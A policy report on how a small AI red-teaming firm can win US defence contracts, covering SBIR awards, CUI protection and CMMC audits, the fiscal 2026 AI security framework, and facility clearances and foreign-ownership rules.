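HiddenLayer, a Texas company that makes software that protects AI systems, has used several of these routes since its founding in March 2022. In October 2023 it announced a $1.25 million SBIR award from AFWERX, the Air Force's innovation arm, to adapt its product to Air Force needs. This was its second SBIR contract (HiddenLayer, 2023), and it was "Direct-to-Phase II", so the company skipped the feasibility study. In April 2024 it won another $1.8 million for work that included research with the University at Buffalo on attacks against AI (HiddenLayer, 2024).

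These two awards total $3.05 million. In its next big defence announcement, in December 2025, HiddenLayer cited $151 billion, the ceiling shared by all holders of SHIELD, the Missile Defense Agency's ten-year contract list. Washington Technology's *MDA awards 1,014 companies slots on $151B Golden Dome contract vehicle* (2025) reports that the agency received 2,463 proposals. It eventually awarded about 2,440 places, so nearly every bidder got one. HiddenLayer attributed its selection to successful past performance, but the agency rejected so few bidders that selection does little to distinguish any one company.

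An agency spokesperson quoted in SpaceNews' *Missile Defense Agency clarifies ‘SHIELD’ vendor selection* warned against reading much into the list, saying that the initial awards "are not for firm requirements". HiddenLayer does not appear to have announced an order under SHIELD as of early December 2026.

In June 2026, HiddenLayer (2026) announced that it had reached "awardable" status on the Tradewinds marketplace. Three months later it raised $100 million from investors, about 33 times the combined value of its two Air Force awards. SiliconANGLE's *As AI security concerns rise, HiddenLayer raises $100M and Huskeys bags $27M* (2026) reports more than 50 new customers in a year and a more than tenfold rise in annual recurring revenue, but doesn't give defence's share of either. HiddenLayer's government awards may have helped it win customers and investors, but they were too small to sustain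 a startup without other income for long.

### Working under a larger firm

A small company can also supply its product to a prime contractor, the firm that holds the contract with the government. For example, Noblis' *Test and Evaluation (T&E) Fact Sheet* (2023) lists the non-profit Noblis as a prime contractor under the testing agreement and the startup CalypsoAI as its teammate. CalypsoAI's tool checks how hacking and corrupted data affect models.

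To join such a team, a startup has to persuade the prime instead of bidding to the government itself. The two firms agree on who will do what, the prime puts this into its proposal, and the startup gets paid when the government orders that work. The prime handles most of the procurement rules and may already have cleared staff and offices. In return, it takes part of the price and controls access to the customer. The arrangement is also awkward for an assurance firm if the prime built the AI under test, because the firm would be reporting flaws to the company that pays it. A teammate has no more guarantee of work than the prime does, and the HigherGov data show no orders for anyone on this agreement.

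### Why prototypes stall

Many prototypes work but don't lead to a lasting purchase, partly because of budget timing. Each military service plans its spending about two years ahead in a Program Objective Memorandum. Suppose the Army tries the example firm's software in December 2026 and likes it. Fiscal 2027 has already begun, and the Army has largely settled its request for fiscal 2028. The first plan with room for a new item is the one for fiscal 2029, which starts in October 2028. Unless the programme office can take money from something else, the firm has to wait 22 months, during which its payroll will cost about $9 million.

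The 2026 law created "strategic breakthrough awards", which are meant to close this gap by giving up to $30 million to firms that have already won a Phase II award. The firm must match the award in full with new private money or other government funds. For a defence award, a senior official must also commit to putting the product in the service's spending plan, and at least 20% of the matching money must be new Pentagon money from outside the first two SBIR phases. A company that wants the full $30 million must therefore find another $30 million, including at least $6 million from the Pentagon. HiddenLayer might manage this, but the example firm almost certainly could not.

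A prototype also needs a programme office to adopt it, support it and justify its cost every year, even if DIU or a prize office pays for the trial. Finding such an office is harder for an assurance tool than for a drone or a radio, because a red-teaming tool could help dozens of programmes and each has a reason to wait for another to pay.

The Pentagon can move quickly when an owner exists. Fore (2026) reports that the Boston startup Code Metal took less than 12 months to win an $80 million contract to modernise WarMatrix, the department's wargaming software. The Pentagon already had WarMatrix and wanted it improved, so nobody had to create a programme for the product. Code Metal was also worth $1.25 billion and had far more money to survive a delay than most assurance startups have.

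Programme offices also often buy testing late. By the time an outside tester arrives, the office may have signed a contract that gives outsiders no access to the model and sets aside no money for retests. A serious flaw found at this stage threatens a delivery date the office has already promised.

### Whether the rules lead programmes to buy testing

*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) looks for the origin of such omissions in the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main procedure for acquiring software. A programme on this pathway first writes plans, including a test strategy, and then develops and releases the software in short cycles.

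Lugo and Davis invented two programmes and took both through the planning phase on paper. One was an AI system that combines images, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a human operator. The other was conventional software that works out fuel-efficient flight plans. Using the same rules for both allowed them to separate problems specific to AI from general vagueness in the rules. They then rated the guidance on five concerns as explicit, partial or absent. For the flight planner the guidance was generally sufficient. For the targeting system they found more gaps:

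| Concern | Guidance for the AI system | What the programme office has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | How to bring separate CDAO guidance into its test strategy |
| Data | Partial | How to record the origin, labelling quality and versions of training data |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | How to link each release to the exact data, model and software behind it |
| Upkeep | Partial | How much performance may drift before the model needs retraining or fresh approval |
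| Human oversight | Partial | How to check, before development starts, that people can override the system |

Testing came out best, which suggests that a shortage of testing guidance is not the main obstacle for assurance firms. The difficulty is that the AI-specific guidance is in supplementary documents, so an office that doesn't know about them can write a test strategy suited to ordinary software and leave the AI supplier to define the rest. White House guidance on buying AI also supports contract terms for continued testing, independent evaluation and government-controlled test data. An assurance firm benefits from these terms only if the programme office puts them in the supplier's contract.

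Lugo and Davis recommend a separate branch of the pathway for AI, with required content for each plan. Their evidence is limited. Only one of them did the rating, because the other had much less experience of defence acquisition, so nobody checked whether a second expert would agree. They also studied documents rather than real contracts, so their results show where a programme office could go wrong but not how often this happens.

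In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for the Naval Postgraduate School, Courtney (2026), a Navy engineering officer, points out that each service sets its own standard of evidence. If the Air Force approves an AI system that predicts engine failures and the Navy wants to adapt it for ship turbines, the Navy doesn't even have to read the Air Force's test results. This causes delays that the Pentagon's leaders want to avoid. A January 2026 memorandum, which also required "any lawful use" wording in AI contracts, called for new models to reach military users within 30 days of public release.

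Courtney proposes a joint certification board with three levels of scrutiny. Low-risk office tools, such as chatbots and document summarisers, would go through automated checks within 72 hours. Systems that support missions, such as logistics planners, would get a 15-day review in which one service builds on another's certification. Weapons, targeting and other safety-critical systems would need a full assurance case presented to a joint authority.

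Every model would also come with an AI bill of materials. It would describe the model, its data and its training history, list any pre-trained parts and software the model depends on, and set out the government's rights to each component. It would include the results of red teaming, which Courtney wants to make compulsory at the model-testing stage of every AI programme.

Compulsory red teaming would help the example firm more than another vendor list, because programme offices would have to plan and pay for the testing early. The bill of materials would let a second customer reuse the firm's results, but this could also reduce repeat sales. The lowest level of scrutiny looks too lenient in some cases. A chatbot that answers questions about leave policy poses little risk, but one connected to CUI could leak that information, and automated checks may miss attacks that their designers did not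 foresee.

Courtney gives no cost estimate and expects the services to resist losing control of certification. To reassure them, the board would return its authority if it missed its own deadlines during the first 18 months. Developers of closed models may object too, since few will want to hand over a full training history.

### The best route for the example firm

The example firm should apply for an Army SBIR award and aim for a Phase III purchase. Unlike many applicants, it already has an Army programme office that wants its software for a particular network. Phase III would let this office buy the software without inviting rivals to bid. The firm could develop and demonstrate the software on unclassified systems before its engineers need access to anything Secret.

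A prototype agreement could also lead to a purchase without a second competition, but the firm would have to wait for an office to publish a problem that suits its product. A subcontract might bring in money sooner and would be the best fallback, as long as the prime contractor did not build the model under test. Applying to the marketplace costs little, so the firm could do that as well.

SBIR funds do not cover Phase III, so before writing a proposal, the firm should ask the programme office which budget line would pay for it, and in which year.

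## Protecting unclassified defence data on the company's own network

With an Army research award, the example firm would receive data as well as money. The programme office might send a description of the model, some logistics records to test it with, and the names of the officers who use it. This data may all be unclassified, but if any of it is controlled unclassified information (CUI), federal security rules apply to every laptop, mailbox and cloud account that holds it.

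### What counts as CUI in a red-teaming job

According to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), information can be CUI only if the government creates or holds it, or a company does so on the government's behalf. This excludes information in a company's own systems that neither came from a federal agency nor was created for one. Federal contract information, a less sensitive category, covers other non-public material that a company receives or produces under a contract.

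The origin of a document therefore matters as much as its content. For the example firm, the definitions would probably work out like this:

| Holding | Probable status |
|---|---|
| Hostile prompts and software the firm wrote before the contract | Neither category |
| Delivery schedules and routine emails with the programme office | Federal contract information |
| The Army's technical description of the model, its databases and its tools | CUI, if the Army restricts who may receive it |
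| Test data drawn from real logistics or personnel records | Usually CUI |
| Test data the firm invented from public sources | Often neither, unless it reveals how the Army works |
| The list of prompts that broke the Army's model | CUI, or classified if the Army decides the harm would be serious enough |

People overlook the last row because the firm writes that list itself. The government's CUI register includes a category for vulnerabilities in information systems. A contractor's duties extend to protected information it develops while doing the work, even if the Army has not sent it a marked document.

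Suppose one of those prompts also breaks the commercial model on which the Army's version is based, and the firm wants to sell the prompt to banks as part of its product. The firm found the prompt while working for the Army, and publishing it could show an enemy how to attack the Army's system. The firm should get a written answer from the contracting officer before reusing it.

SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) mentions industry complaints that the Pentagon marks CUI inconsistently. Marking too much raises a company's costs, since every extra document can bring another computer under the rules. If too little is marked, the company has to guess what it must protect. Some CUI is also subject to export controls, and the firm's foreign co-founder needs a licence to see it unless they are a permanent resident.

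### What the contract requires

The main duties come from a standard contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012. It requires a company that holds CUI to follow NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements in 14 groups. Some are technical, such as encrypting data and logging user activity, while others cover staff training, visitors and the disposal of old disks. NIST published a third revision of the list in May 2024, but the Pentagon still holds contractors to the second.

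The company must report a cyber incident to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering it if the incident affects protected data or the systems holding it. It must also preserve images of the affected machines for at least 90 days, hand over any malware it isolates, and give investigators access if they ask. It must pass the clause on to subcontractors that will handle the same kind of data.

An outside cloud service that stores or processes CUI for the company must meet the Moderate baseline of FedRAMP, the federal scheme for vetting cloud services, or an equivalent standard. Under a Pentagon memorandum of December 2023, a service counts as equivalent only if a recognised outside assessor finds every control in place. The provider must also be willing to support the incident-reporting duties.

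This rule complicates the use of commercial AI models as tools. The example firm might send thousands of transcripts to a model that judges whether each attack succeeded. If the transcripts contain CUI, the model's provider is processing CUI, so the firm needs a version of the service that meets the federal standard, and a promise not to train on customers' data isn't enough. The same requirement applies to a coding assistant that can read the project folder or a transcription tool that joins a meeting about the Army's weaknesses. An engineer who pastes the list of successful attacks into an ordinary chatbot account has probably created a reportable incident.

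The firm could instead run an open-weight model on its own machines. That avoids the cloud rule but brings those machines under the 110 requirements, and the open model may be a worse judge.

The firm could also arrange the job so that it never receives the data. If Army staff run the software on an Army network and keep the results, the firm may hold no CUI. But a red-teaming firm that can't see which attacks worked will struggle to improve its product or help the customer fix problems. The Pentagon generally leaves its certification clauses out of solicitations solely for commercial off-the-shelf products, according to JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*.

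### How the score works, and what a false one costs

A company scores itself by starting at 110 and subtracting 5, 3 or 1 points for each requirement it has not met, depending on how much harm the gap could do. The deductions can total more than 110, so a score can fall as low as −203. A company without a written security plan for its system can't produce a score.

Suppose the example firm finds these gaps:

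| Gap | Deduction |
|---|---|
| It does not scan its systems for vulnerabilities | 5 |
| It keeps inadequate logs of activity on its network | 5 |
| Only administrators and remote users need a second login factor | 3 |
| It encrypts CUI with software that lacks federal validation | 3 |
| Staff have more access than their jobs require | 3 |
| It has never rehearsed its incident response plan | 1 |
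| Nobody gets an alert when logging fails | 1 |
| **Total** | **21** |

The firm's score is 110 − 21 = 89. BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension* gives 88 as the score needed to post a self-assessment with "conditional" status, which allows a company to win a contract while it fixes the remaining gaps. The firm is one point above that but doesn't yet qualify, because the rules generally let a company postpone only one-point items, with an exception for encryption that works but lacks validation. It must first fix the scanning, logging, login and access problems. That raises its score to 105, and it then has 180 days to close the other three gaps.

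A senior person at the company has to affirm the score. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes false claims for government money can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a founder who signs without checking the score has little protection. If the Army had paid the firm $2 million and a court treated the whole payment as a loss, the damages would be $6 million, more than a year's payroll.

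Hive Systems, which sells compliance help, cites settlements of $4.6 million with the contractor MORSE Corp and $875,000 with the Georgia Tech Research Corporation in its post *Update on the CMMC Pause*. The post stresses that liability comes from the false certification, even if no one steals any data. According to the Justice Department, MORSE had reported a score of 104. A consultant later told the company its real score was −142, and MORSE took almost a year to correct the figure.

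### The three CMMC levels

The security duties are older than CMMC, the Pentagon's scheme for checking that companies carry them out. The scheme has three levels:

| Level | Information | Requirements | Check, as the Pentagon designed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | Self-assessment every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | Self-assessment every three years, or an accredited outside assessor where the CUI is defence-related |
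| 3 | CUI for the most critical programmes | 110, plus 24 more | Government assessors every three years |

Companies at Levels 2 and 3 must also affirm every year that they still comply. The programme office chooses the level for each contract. A red-teaming firm that holds technical details of an Army model would normally need Level 2 and, under the original plan, would have needed an outside assessor.

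### Why the Pentagon suspended the audits

The Pentagon planned to introduce the scheme in four phases. Phase I began on 10 November 2025 and relied on self-assessment. From 10 November 2026, Phase II would have made outside audits a condition of many contracts involving CUI. Level 3 reviews would have followed a year later, and the scheme would have applied in full a year after that.

By December 2025 there were only 92 authorised assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors. GAO warned in March 2026 that the Pentagon had not worked out what to do if these were too few. Officials replied that they could waive the audits, but GAO said frequent waivers would defeat the purpose of the audits. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) cites experts who thought the Pentagon needed thousands of assessors rather than about 100.

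The Pentagon estimated in its rulemaking that roughly 76,600 companies would eventually need an outside audit at Level 2. On a three-year cycle, that is about 25,500 audits a year, or 280 for each of the 92 auditing organisations, which is more than one every working day. The phased start would have reduced the rush but not eliminated it.

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended Phase II of CMMC. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports that government research had suggested the audits would drive many businesses out of defence work. *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (Ramish and Prince, 2026) quotes the suspension memorandum, which called the scheme "structurally incompatible" with the department's need to expand its supplier base quickly.

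The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) turned the decision into instructions for contracting officers. They must amend open solicitations as soon as practicable, and existing contracts by the next option period or scheduled administrative change. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) confirms that they must remove both the outside audits at Level 2 and the government assessments at Level 3. The deviation still allows programme offices to ask for self-assessments at Level 1 or 2. The 7012 clause and the 110 requirements remain, and the government can still send its own assessors to selected companies.

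A reform task force first met on 16 July and had 60 days to review the whole scheme. The Pentagon had also issued a request for information that asked, among other things, which of the 110 requirements reduce risk and which mainly create paperwork. Replies were due by 14 August. In September the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said it had received more than 1,100 replies, totalling over 10,000 pages, and that over half supported the pause. Davies wanted a scheme that relied less on checks at a single point in time.

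Some contractors misread a September revision of the acquisition rules as delaying CMMC to 2028. Hive Systems' *No, CMMC Wasn't Pushed to 2028* shows that the CMMC wording had not changed. Until 9 November 2028, a programme office may decide whether a contract needs a CMMC level. After that date, the CMMC clause becomes standard wherever a contractor's systems will handle CUI or federal contract information.

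In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, which Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* summarises. The quicker ones include consistent guidance for assessors, better CUI marking and clearer rules on which systems a company must protect. The slower ones include crediting other security certificates, allowing different deadlines for fixing gaps and adopting the third revision of the NIST list. The task force also discussed restarting Phase II in a narrower form. These options had no official approval, and the Pentagon does not appear to have adopted any of them or set a new audit date by early December 2026.

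### Do audits drive small firms out?

The official cost estimates differ because they count different things. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, gives the Pentagon's estimate for a small company's first outside assessment at Level 2 as about $102,000. Around $31,000 of this goes to the assessor, and the rest pays for preparation, documents and staff time. The Small Business Administration (SBA) estimates that total costs can reach about $594,000, including the cost of securing a weak network.

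For the example firm, the first figure is about 2% of annual payroll and the second about 12%. The Pentagon leaves out the cost of security work because the 7012 clause has required contractors to do that work since 2017. That reasoning is legally fair, but a startup that has never had a defence contract still has to build everything at once.

The objection to audits is strongest for newcomers. A firm seeking its first award might have to pay for new systems and an assessment before it could compete, while an established contractor already has both. A company on a fixed-price contract has to recover the cost through its bids, and recovers nothing from those it loses. Prime contractors make this worse by demanding Level 2 from subcontractors that don't currently need CUI, in case they need it later. SBA head Kelly Loeffler called the scheme an "untenable barrier".

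The case for audits starts with contractors' record under self-assessment. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently protect CUI, and a 2022 review of ten research contractors found that all ten violated the NIST standards. Ten companies are too few to give a reliable rate for the whole industry, but if 80% of such contractors had complied, the chance of picking ten violators at random would be about one in ten million. George Mason University's *CMMC Phase 2 Delay* (2026) adds that self-assessment is not the same as an independent check. A month after the suspension, Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, argued in *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* (2026) that this was the wrong time to loosen the standard. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and so has a stake in the outcome, also defends the audits but supports changes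 that would cut duplicate paperwork and inconsistent rulings.

On this evidence, the suspension addresses the smaller part of the problem. If a company really faces costs of $594,000, the $102,000 assessment is about a sixth of the total, and the company still has to pay the rest. The replies to the Pentagon's request also suggest this. Hive Systems, drawing on a Federal News Network investigation, reports that internal summaries covered 997 replies, 509 from the defence industry. Companies complained about audit fees, but also about software licences, specialised systems, documentation and not knowing what they had to protect. Nobody yet knows how many firms the audits would have driven away, because the Pentagon stopped them before they became a general requirement.

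Subsidies and clearer marking would address the larger costs without dropping the assessment. CSIS suggests ten-year government loans, repaid through contract prices, and notes that Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already offer grants that can pay for CMMC preparation. The National Security Agency offers contractors free scanning of internet-facing systems, automated penetration testing and a service that blocks malicious websites. More than 500 companies were using the penetration testing by August 2025. These tools meet only some of the 110 requirements, but the example firm could use them to close the scanning gap for which it lost five points.

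The pause also shifts risk onto the people who sign a company's own statements. Government-contracts lawyers Ramish and Prince expect those statements to face closer scrutiny under the False Claims Act now that no outside assessor checks them. An assurance firm has a further reason to pay for a voluntary audit, because it may hold a list of ways to defeat a military model, and customers will reasonably doubt a security company that has only assessed itself. The firm should first move its defence work to a small separate network. If only five of its 25 staff handle CUI, it then has far fewer accounts and machines to secure and assess.

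### The AI security framework in the 2026 defence act

A perfect score of 110 on NIST SP 800-171 is weak evidence that an AI model is secure, because the standard is meant to keep CUI confidential. A developer could meet every requirement and still train a model on data that an enemy had poisoned, or keep the weights of a commercial model, which may not be CUI, on a poorly secured server.

Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI it acquires, including the source code, the weights, and the data and methods behind a model. The section 1533 framework is separate and covers how the Pentagon assesses AI models.

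The framework has to cover continuous monitoring and threats such as insiders, supply-chain risks like poisoned data, tampering by adversaries, and the theft or accidental exposure of models. The requirements are supposed to rise with the risk, with particular attention to the highly capable systems that foreign intelligence services would most want to steal. Congress wanted the Pentagon to build on existing standards, including NIST's publications and CMMC, and to apply the framework to contractors through the defence acquisition rules.

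The act leaves the specific controls to the Pentagon. A frontier developer might have to limit which employees can copy a model's weights, record where training data came from and watch for attempts to extract the model. The framework might also cover an assurance firm that stores a copy of the Army's model on its own servers for testing. The firm could reduce that exposure by testing through an interface on the Army's network, but it then couldn't try attacks that need direct access to the weights.

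Congress asked for a progress update by 16 June 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the framework by early December. A contract clause would fit in the part of the acquisition rules that covers information security, but the changes that Hive Systems lists in the September revision of that part concern drones, employees' personal data and Chinese military companies, not AI security. The suspension complicates the framework, because Congress expected it to build on CMMC and the Pentagon has not decided whether outside audits will return. Without outside audits or government assessors, the Pentagon would have to rely mainly on a developer's own word that its weights are safe from a foreign intelligence service.

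## How a company and its staff are cleared for classified work

Before the example firm's engineers can use the Army's Secret network, DCSA must grant the company a facility clearance, and each engineer who will see Secret information needs a personal clearance. Meeting the CUI rules isn't enough. Both clearances come under the federal industrial security rule, 32 CFR Part 117.

### The company, the person and the room

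A facility clearance applies to a company, not a building. MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2026) found that newcomers often confuse it with approval of a secure room, and some stay out of defence work because they think they must build one. Another company already held an equivalent approval from an intelligence agency but didn't recognise the Pentagon's term, so it repeated the whole process unnecessarily.

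| Approval | Who usually decides | What it allows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility clearance | DCSA | The company may have access to classified information up to a set level, and may put staff forward for clearances | Keeping classified material on its premises |
| Personal clearance | DCSA | The employee may see information up to a set level | Anything the employee doesn't need for the job |
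| Approval of a room | DCSA, or the Defense Intelligence Agency for the most sensitive intelligence | Staff may store or discuss classified material there | Connecting a computer to a classified network |

The example firm doesn't need a SCIF (Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility), a room approved for the most sensitive intelligence. Its engineers will work at an Army site, so it can ask for a "non-possessing" clearance, which covers access to classified information but not storage. But the engineers will also have to write their reports at the site. If the Army classifies the list of prompts that broke its model, nobody can take the list back to the firm's office to improve the product.

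### From sponsorship to a decision

A company can apply for a facility clearance only if a government body or a cleared contractor sponsors it and shows that the company needs access to classified information. The usual proof is DD Form 254, the contract's security specification, which sets out what classified information the contractor will see and how to protect it.

The company then sends DCSA its ownership records, a list of its key managers, a signed security agreement and Standard Form 328, which discloses foreign ties. *BRIDGES*, a guide from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, lists the main conditions. The company must be organised under US law, located in the United States, known for honest dealing and not under too much foreign influence. The government charges no fee.

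The rule requires the company to fill three posts with US citizens who hold clearances at the company's own level:

- The senior management official, normally the chief executive, answers for the whole security programme.
- The facility security officer runs it from day to day, including staff clearances and training.
- The insider threat official looks for signs that an employee may be misusing access.

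One person can serve as both facility security officer and insider threat official, which helps a 25-person company. DCSA decides whether other directors and executives need clearances or whether the board can formally exclude them from classified information.

Insider-threat monitoring is unusually difficult for a red-teaming firm because its engineers download attack tools, try to extract hidden data and look for ways around controls, as a spy might. The firm will need a record of which attacks it approved and on which systems, or its monitoring will either raise constant false alarms or miss a real theft.

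None of the three officials has to know anything about cybersecurity. MITRE wants to add a fourth, an information system security manager, and puts the full-time salary at $119,000 to $164,000. That would be 2.4% to 3.3% of the example firm's payroll, although MITRE would let companies fill the post part-time.

Each manager and engineer who needs a personal clearance completes a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, finances, drug use and foreign contacts. Investigators check the answers, an adjudicator decides, and automated checks continue for as long as the person holds the clearance. The firm can save time by hiring people who are already cleared, but they can't use their clearances there until the firm itself is cleared. Moving an existing clearance between government bodies took some of MITRE's interviewees days and others more than a year.

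Government officials told MITRE that more than half of companies' first applications contained errors or gaps. Companies didn't dispute this, but they complained that DCSA reports errors a few at a time, so they fix one batch only to receive another. They also said that regional offices reached different decisions on the same facts.

MITRE's report refers to the experience of 6,734 companies, but MITRE dealt directly with only 70 contractors, including 12 academic institutions. Another 6,629 companies were represented by 35 consortia and security-service providers. The report's accounts of how the process fails are detailed and often consistent with each other, but they come mainly from people who found the process frustrating.

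After DCSA grants the clearance, the company must inspect itself every year, train its staff, and report changes in its ownership or management and any suspicious contacts. DCSA also sends its own reviewers.

Companies can't always report changes promptly, because DCSA's online system accepts only one set at a time. A company that reports a new director can't report a new investor until DCSA has processed the first change, which can take from a few days to more than a year. Some companies therefore wait and report several changes together, so DCSA learns of them late. This affects startups most because they often raise money and replace managers. Officials told MITRE that they expected a replacement system around mid to late 2027.

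### Foreign ownership and its remedies

Under the industrial security rule, a company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) if a foreign interest has the power to direct its decisions in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. This is true even if the foreign interest has never used that power. Anyone who is not a US citizen or national, including a permanent resident, is a foreign interest.

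Form 328 asks about foreign holders of 5% or more of the voting shares, directors and executives who aren't citizens, foreign debts, foreign contracts and foreign revenue. A "yes" doesn't disqualify the company. DCSA considers how much influence there is, which country it comes from, whether a foreign government is involved and how sensitive the work is. It can then require one of five remedies:

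| Remedy | Normal use | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The foreign investor has no right to a seat on the board | The board names the investor and certifies that it will keep classified information from it |
| Security control agreement | The investor is entitled to a seat but doesn't control the company | At least one outside director joins the board |
| Special security agreement | A foreign owner controls the company | Outside directors must outnumber the owner's representatives |
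| Proxy agreement | A foreign owner controls the company but gives up running it | Cleared US citizens vote the owner's shares |
| Voting trust | A foreign owner controls the company but gives up running it | The owner transfers legal title to its shares to cleared US trustees |

Outside directors are cleared US citizens with no previous ties to the company or its foreign owner, and DCSA must approve them. Under the two security agreements, they sit on a committee that oversees classified work, and the company must control visits and electronic communication with the foreign owner.

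A special security agreement leaves the owner with a say in the business, so the company generally needs an additional government finding before it can see Top Secret or certain other closely held information. It doesn't normally need one for Secret information. A company under a proxy agreement or a voting trust doesn't need the finding, but its owner can decide only a few matters, such as selling or dissolving the company.

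MITRE's interviewees accepted that FOCI is a real risk but thought the process was too slow. Completing and maintaining Form 328 takes companies months of work. DCSA's review and the remedy commonly take 40 weeks or more, and final approval of an agreement and its supporting plans can take years. Companies with approved remedies said buyers still distrusted them, so MITRE recommends training acquisition officials to look at a company's remedy and security rating.

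Foreign ownership reviews may soon extend to unclassified work, because Section 847 of the defence act for fiscal 2020 requires the Pentagon to conduct them for many contractors with contracts above $5 million. MITRE found that companies interpreted the threshold differently and urged the Pentagon to clarify it.

### The foreign co-founder and the 12% investor

If the example firm's foreign co-founder owns 30% of the shares, foreign interests hold 42% of the company, including the European investor's 12%. Permanent residence would satisfy the SBIR and export-control rules, but the co-founder would still be a foreign interest and couldn't hold an ordinary personal clearance.

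The co-founder's role in the company matters most. They can't be chief executive, because the senior management official must be a cleared citizen. If they run research and sit on the board, DCSA would probably require the company to exclude them from classified information and to accept a security control agreement and an outside director. If they leave the board and have no right to appoint anyone to it, a board resolution might be enough.

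DCSA could ask for more if the co-founder had a veto over budgets or hiring, since a 30% holder with strong veto rights may control a company in practice. Under a proxy agreement, the co-founder would keep their shares but could no longer run the company, which few founders would accept in return for a research award.

The European investor is a simpler case. The firm must disclose the stake, but a board resolution should normally be enough to address it if the investor has no right to a board seat. Venture investors often negotiate for a seat, so the firm should settle that question before it seeks sponsorship. It should also find out who put money into the investor's fund, because DCSA would examine a stake backed by a foreign government much more closely.

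The firm's American co-founder should therefore become chief executive now. The firm should also try to complete any funding round before it applies, because a new foreign shareholder would require it to revise Form 328 during the review.

### Why firms need classified work to get classified work

A company needs a reason to see classified information before it can get a facility clearance (FCL), and the reason is normally a classified contract. An interviewee described this to MITRE as "can't get FCL without award". But without a clearance, the company often can't read the request for bids or make a credible offer.

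The rules allow a sponsor to put a company forward at any point in the contracting process, and the government can issue Form 254 with the request for bids. MITRE's interviewees said officials rarely do this. Some contracting officers have never sponsored a company, some are too busy, and some would rather leave it to a prime contractor. One contractor said it helped an office through four to six versions of the form over weeks or months. Training officials and issuing the form earlier could therefore remove much of the problem without a new law.

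Sponsorship by a prime contractor can be quicker, because primes know the process and can coach a newcomer. However, primes prefer subcontractors that are already cleared, and they may gain access to the startup's proprietary information. Special access programmes have extra restrictions and a limited number of places, which primes often give to their own employees first.

A little-used alternative, the Pentagon's Enhanced Security Program, lets outside experts join Secret conversations even though their companies have no clearance. None of the companies that MITRE interviewed had heard of it. MITRE wants the Pentagon to extend the programme to Top Secret and let a few employees use it to read and answer classified requests for bids. The example firm's engineers could use such a programme to find out what the Army needs, but running software on the Secret network would still require the ordinary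 clearances.

### DARPA's BRIDGES pilot

DARPA (2022) announced a more direct solution, a pilot called BRIDGES that would sponsor promising companies before they had won any classified work. The pilot ran for 30 months from March 2023. Companies sent in proposals of about four pages on topics the government chose, and the selected firms joined a consortium led by MITRE.

Joining the consortium gave each firm a contract with a Form 254, which provided the reason it needed to get a clearance. Firms could use classified rooms and networks at MITRE's offices in Massachusetts and Virginia, met officials every quarter, and wrote classified papers proposing new work. DARPA paid each firm $50,000 a year and expected firms to cover half the cost. The payment would cover less than four days of the example firm's payroll, so the main attractions were the clearance and the introductions.

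The pilot sponsored 19 companies, Chang reports in *DARPA's BRIDGES Program Offers Pathfinder for Acquisition Innovation*. The consortium met for the last time in July 2025, but the clearances were to remain valid until September 2026. To keep its clearance after that, a firm needed another classified contract. DARPA does not appear to have published how many of the 19 won one, which is the best measure of whether the pilot worked. That number would help show whether early sponsorship found useful suppliers that the normal process had kept out, or only delayed their exclusion.

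The Space Force's commercial office said in 2025 that it wanted to copy the model, but no successor under its control appears to have started by early December 2026.

BRIDGES produced TurboFCL, software that uses language models to guide applicants through the clearance paperwork, much as tax software does. DARPA paid for it after seeing firms misunderstand the forms, fill them in wrongly and misjudge deadlines. DCSA had rejected some of their applications. According to DARPA's *SBIR* page for the project, companies can use TurboFCL free through December 2026. A DARPA spokesperson told ClearanceJobs that it is "a preparatory tool only". It can help a firm submit an application with fewer errors but can't make DCSA review it sooner.

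### DIU's Bridge Program

Sarah Pearson's programme for sponsoring startups' clearances is called the Bridge Program. It is separate from BRIDGES and much broader. DIU's director, Owen West, created it in a memorandum of 17 August 2026. DefenseScoop's *DIU tries to transition tech to the frontlines faster* quotes its first-year targets, which are to open shared classified sites nationwide, halve the time cyber authorisation takes, and give young companies a way to test their products from start to finish.

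The shared sites are the most advanced part. Commercial operators own and run them, and companies use them as needed, like a shared office. Edwards (2026), in *Defense Innovation Unit Unveils Bridge Program*, reports that four will be in Pennsylvania, including one in Pittsburgh. DIU has contracted for nine more, in places including Austin, San Francisco, Boston, Chicago and New York. Pearson wants sites to open within months of a need arising, with funding based on how much companies use them.

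A shared site could give the example firm somewhere to write classified reports away from the Army's premises, though the firm would still need its own clearance to use one. MITRE supports the idea but warns that operators could in effect choose which companies succeed if they rent scarce rooms to the highest bidder. A large prime contractor could easily outbid a 25-person firm.

Other efforts would add secure space. Harper's (2026) *Pentagon kicks off pursuit of mobile SCIFs to aid defense companies* describes a Pentagon plan for about 50 mobile secure rooms. The Federation of American Scientists' *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces* includes draft legislation for a pilot that would give small firms and universities access to shared rooms.

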